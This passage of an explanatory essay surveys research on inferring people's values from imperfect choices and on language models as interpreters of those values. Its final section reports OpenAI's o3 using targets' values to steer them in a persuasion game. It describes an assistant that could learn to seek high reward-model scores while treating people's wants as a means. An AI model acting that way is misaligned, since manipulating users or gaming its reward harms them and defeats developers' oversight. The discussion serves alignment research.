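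Skalse and Abate also proved that nearly identical behaviour can come from very different rewards. Someone who chooses A 50.1 per cent of the time and someone who chooses it 49.9 per cent of the time are almost impossible to tell apart, but in the noisy-rational model they have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate's scale counts mistaking one for the other as a large error because it ignores how strong the preferences are. The mistake does little harm if both people are nearly indifferent, but it could do a lot of harm to someone who cares very much and chooses almost at random, for instance because they can't understand the options.

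Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they also found a bad worst case. They showed that when actions can vary continuously, as with steering, for any set of observed actions there is a possible person who is very close to the assumed model but whose wants the observer would get badly wrong. This person is contrived, because their behaviour departs from the model at precisely the actions in the data.

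To exclude such cases, Hong and colleagues added a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that raising the value of an option never makes a person less inclined to choose it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred rewards is at most 2/c times the average error in the model of the person, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the model's error halves this limit, so improving models of people steadily reduces how wrong the inferred rewards can be on average. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

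They also tested this with a game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate the group, then tried to infer where the players wanted to land, using models of the players that ranged from near-perfect pilots to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the inference, with no sudden large errors.

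The test was easy because the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, a single number. Human values have an enormous number of parts, which could offset one another as the pleasure and discomfort of the dessert do. Hong and colleagues also assumed that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object to this assumption, which excludes the ambiguity behind their own results. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards, because two reward functions can be very close numerically and still rank all plans in opposite orders.

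The two sets of results are compatible. A fairly good model of a person's mistakes should be enough if the observer already knows roughly what kinds of things the person could want, but it may not be if the person could want anything at all. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their worst cases, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

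An observer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Someone who took the $45 because nobody told them about the gamble reveals nothing about their attitude to risk. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which such errors were sometimes catastrophic.

### When mistakes make values easier to see

People who sometimes choose the worse option can be easier to learn from than perfectly rational people. A perfectly rational person always chooses the better option, whether it is better by a little or a lot, so an observer can learn the order of their preferences but not the strength. If an observer knows that someone's β is 1 and sees them choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, the observer can infer that the gap in value between A and B is about 1.

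Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight types of bias, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, in small artificial environments. When the observer knew the bias and had enough data, some degree of bias also made rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did, for every type except one based on prospect theory.

One example is a driver merging between two cars. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges in much the same way however much she values speed. If she plans only three steps ahead, she swerves off the road to overtake if she values speed enough, and otherwise merges. There were four possible sets of values, so an observer started with 1.386 nats (a standard unit of uncertainty). Watching the driver who planned three steps ahead reduced this uncertainty by 0.696 nats, compared with 0.004 for the one who planned seven.

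The benefit disappears if the observer mistakes a bias for random noise. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they never noticed the large one further away. An observer who uses the noisy-rational model will conclude that the person doesn't value the large reward much. In Chan's simulations, this kind of error was sometimes so harmful that the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep their original guess.

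But an approximate model of the bias was often good enough. An observer who knew that a person was short-sighted, but not how short-sighted, usually did much better than one who assumed the person's mistakes were random noise. This is encouraging because psychologists know a good deal about the types of mistakes people make, but much less about how strongly a given person makes them. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because there is no independent way to check what a real person wants. Asking people would introduce any errors they make about themselves.

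### Language models as interpreters

A language model is trained on countless explanations of why people do things, so it starts with something like the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought people must rely on. These assumptions effectively rule out, for example, the possibility that a shopper hates everything in her basket. This is probably the best practical answer to their theorem, although it leaves the model with people's assumptions, including the false ones.

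More capable models seem to rely more on those assumptions. In Liu and colleagues' test with bags of candy, Llama-3-8B's inferences without a chain of thought had a correlation of 0.20 with those of an ideal observer who assumes that people are rational. For GPT-4o with a chain of thought, the correlation was 0.95. But the experiment compared inferences only with other inferences, not with what the people who chose the candy really wanted.

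A language model can also ask people about their preferences. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tested whether models could discover a user's unstated preferences through conversation. In general they could, but their success varied a lot with the task and topic. GPT-4o played the users, which let the researchers know the right answers in advance. These simulated users were probably more consistent and forthcoming than real people.

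*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn one another's social preferences, reaches the more optimistic conclusion that an observer can use choices alone to infer the values behind them in fine detail, with a realistic sense of how uncertain those inferences are. This is possible when the model of how people choose is right. A wrong model can give equally detailed results with equally little stated uncertainty, because the stated uncertainty usually covers only the possibilities that the model includes.

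Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to language models. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, told models to adopt 24 sets of priorities, such as concern for the environment or for their own payoff, and had them play three games about shared resources. They estimated the models' preferences and decision errors together, allowing for short planning horizons, repetition and random lapses. The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions, and a description fitted to one game helped predict behaviour in the others. Preferences measured with standard economic questionnaires did not consistently help predict behaviour in the games.

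This is a better check than anyone can run on people, because the researchers chose the priorities themselves. It is still imperfect because a model may not follow its instructions, so a mismatch could come from the model or from the method.

### Values that depend on unfamiliar concepts

The mathematics so far assumes that the observer and the person describe the world in the same terms. A reward function scores each state of the world, and both sides use the same list of states. John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, argued in 2020 that this assumption hides a difficulty he called the pointers problem. People's values are about things in their own picture of the world, many of which they never observe directly. Someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than to see the friend smile or to keep believing that the friend is happy. An AI can serve that wish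 only if something in its own picture of the world corresponds to the friend's happiness and the AI finds it.

Real systems already face a version of this. *Learning from Failures* (2025) describes a set-up in which the reward for an answer is a weighted sum of numbers that a pre-trained network computes from the text, so learning what people want means finding the weights. If no weighted sum of those numbers matches what people care about, no amount of data will produce the right weights, and the method will settle on whichever weights fit the ratings best. Chen's text measures may have failed in a similar way, by capturing something other than the quality people had in mind.

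The problem is smaller if capable learners tend to arrive at the same concepts, but whether they do is disputed. Language models have an advantage because they learn from people's own words and can use "happy" much as people do. The network therefore probably contains a useful counterpart to the human concept, but developers still have to connect it to what the system pursues. Some human concepts may also have no counterpart in reality. If someone wants to keep the ghost in their attic content, an AI that knows there is no ghost has to work out what the person would want if they knew that too. Their past behaviour may provide little evidence of this.

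### Knowing what people want without wanting it

Even a perfect model of someone's values would not make an AI share them. A con artist may understand very well that a victim wants to provide for his children, and use this to sell him a worthless investment. AI safety researchers sometimes use the phrase "knows but doesn't care" to describe a machine that understands human values but doesn't share them.

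In the persuasion game MindGames, OpenAI's o3 used what it knew of its targets' values to steer them towards a particular proposal, a mild example of using knowledge of people's values for another aim. In the usual training of assistants, knowledge and aims come from separate steps. A reward model first learns to predict what raters prefer, and developers then train the assistant to score well with it. The assistant could learn to do what people want, or to get a high score and treat people's wants as a means to that. As long as both aims lead to the same answers, developers can't tell from the scores which one the assistant has learned.

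Better models of people therefore remove only one source of failure. An AI that misunderstands its users can harm them while trying to help. One that understands them perfectly but has a different aim can do more harm, because it can predict what they will agree to.

Finding out which kind of system one has means inferring its values from what it does, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to machines as much as to people. When researchers offer language models a series of choices between outcomes, the models show coherent preferences, including some their developers never intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences motivated the models in ordinary writing tasks, including essays, translations and summaries of grant proposals. They concluded that coherent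 preferences in a choice test are not evidence that the model will act on them elsewhere. Worrying or reassuring answers in such a test may therefore reveal little about how the model will behave in other tasks.
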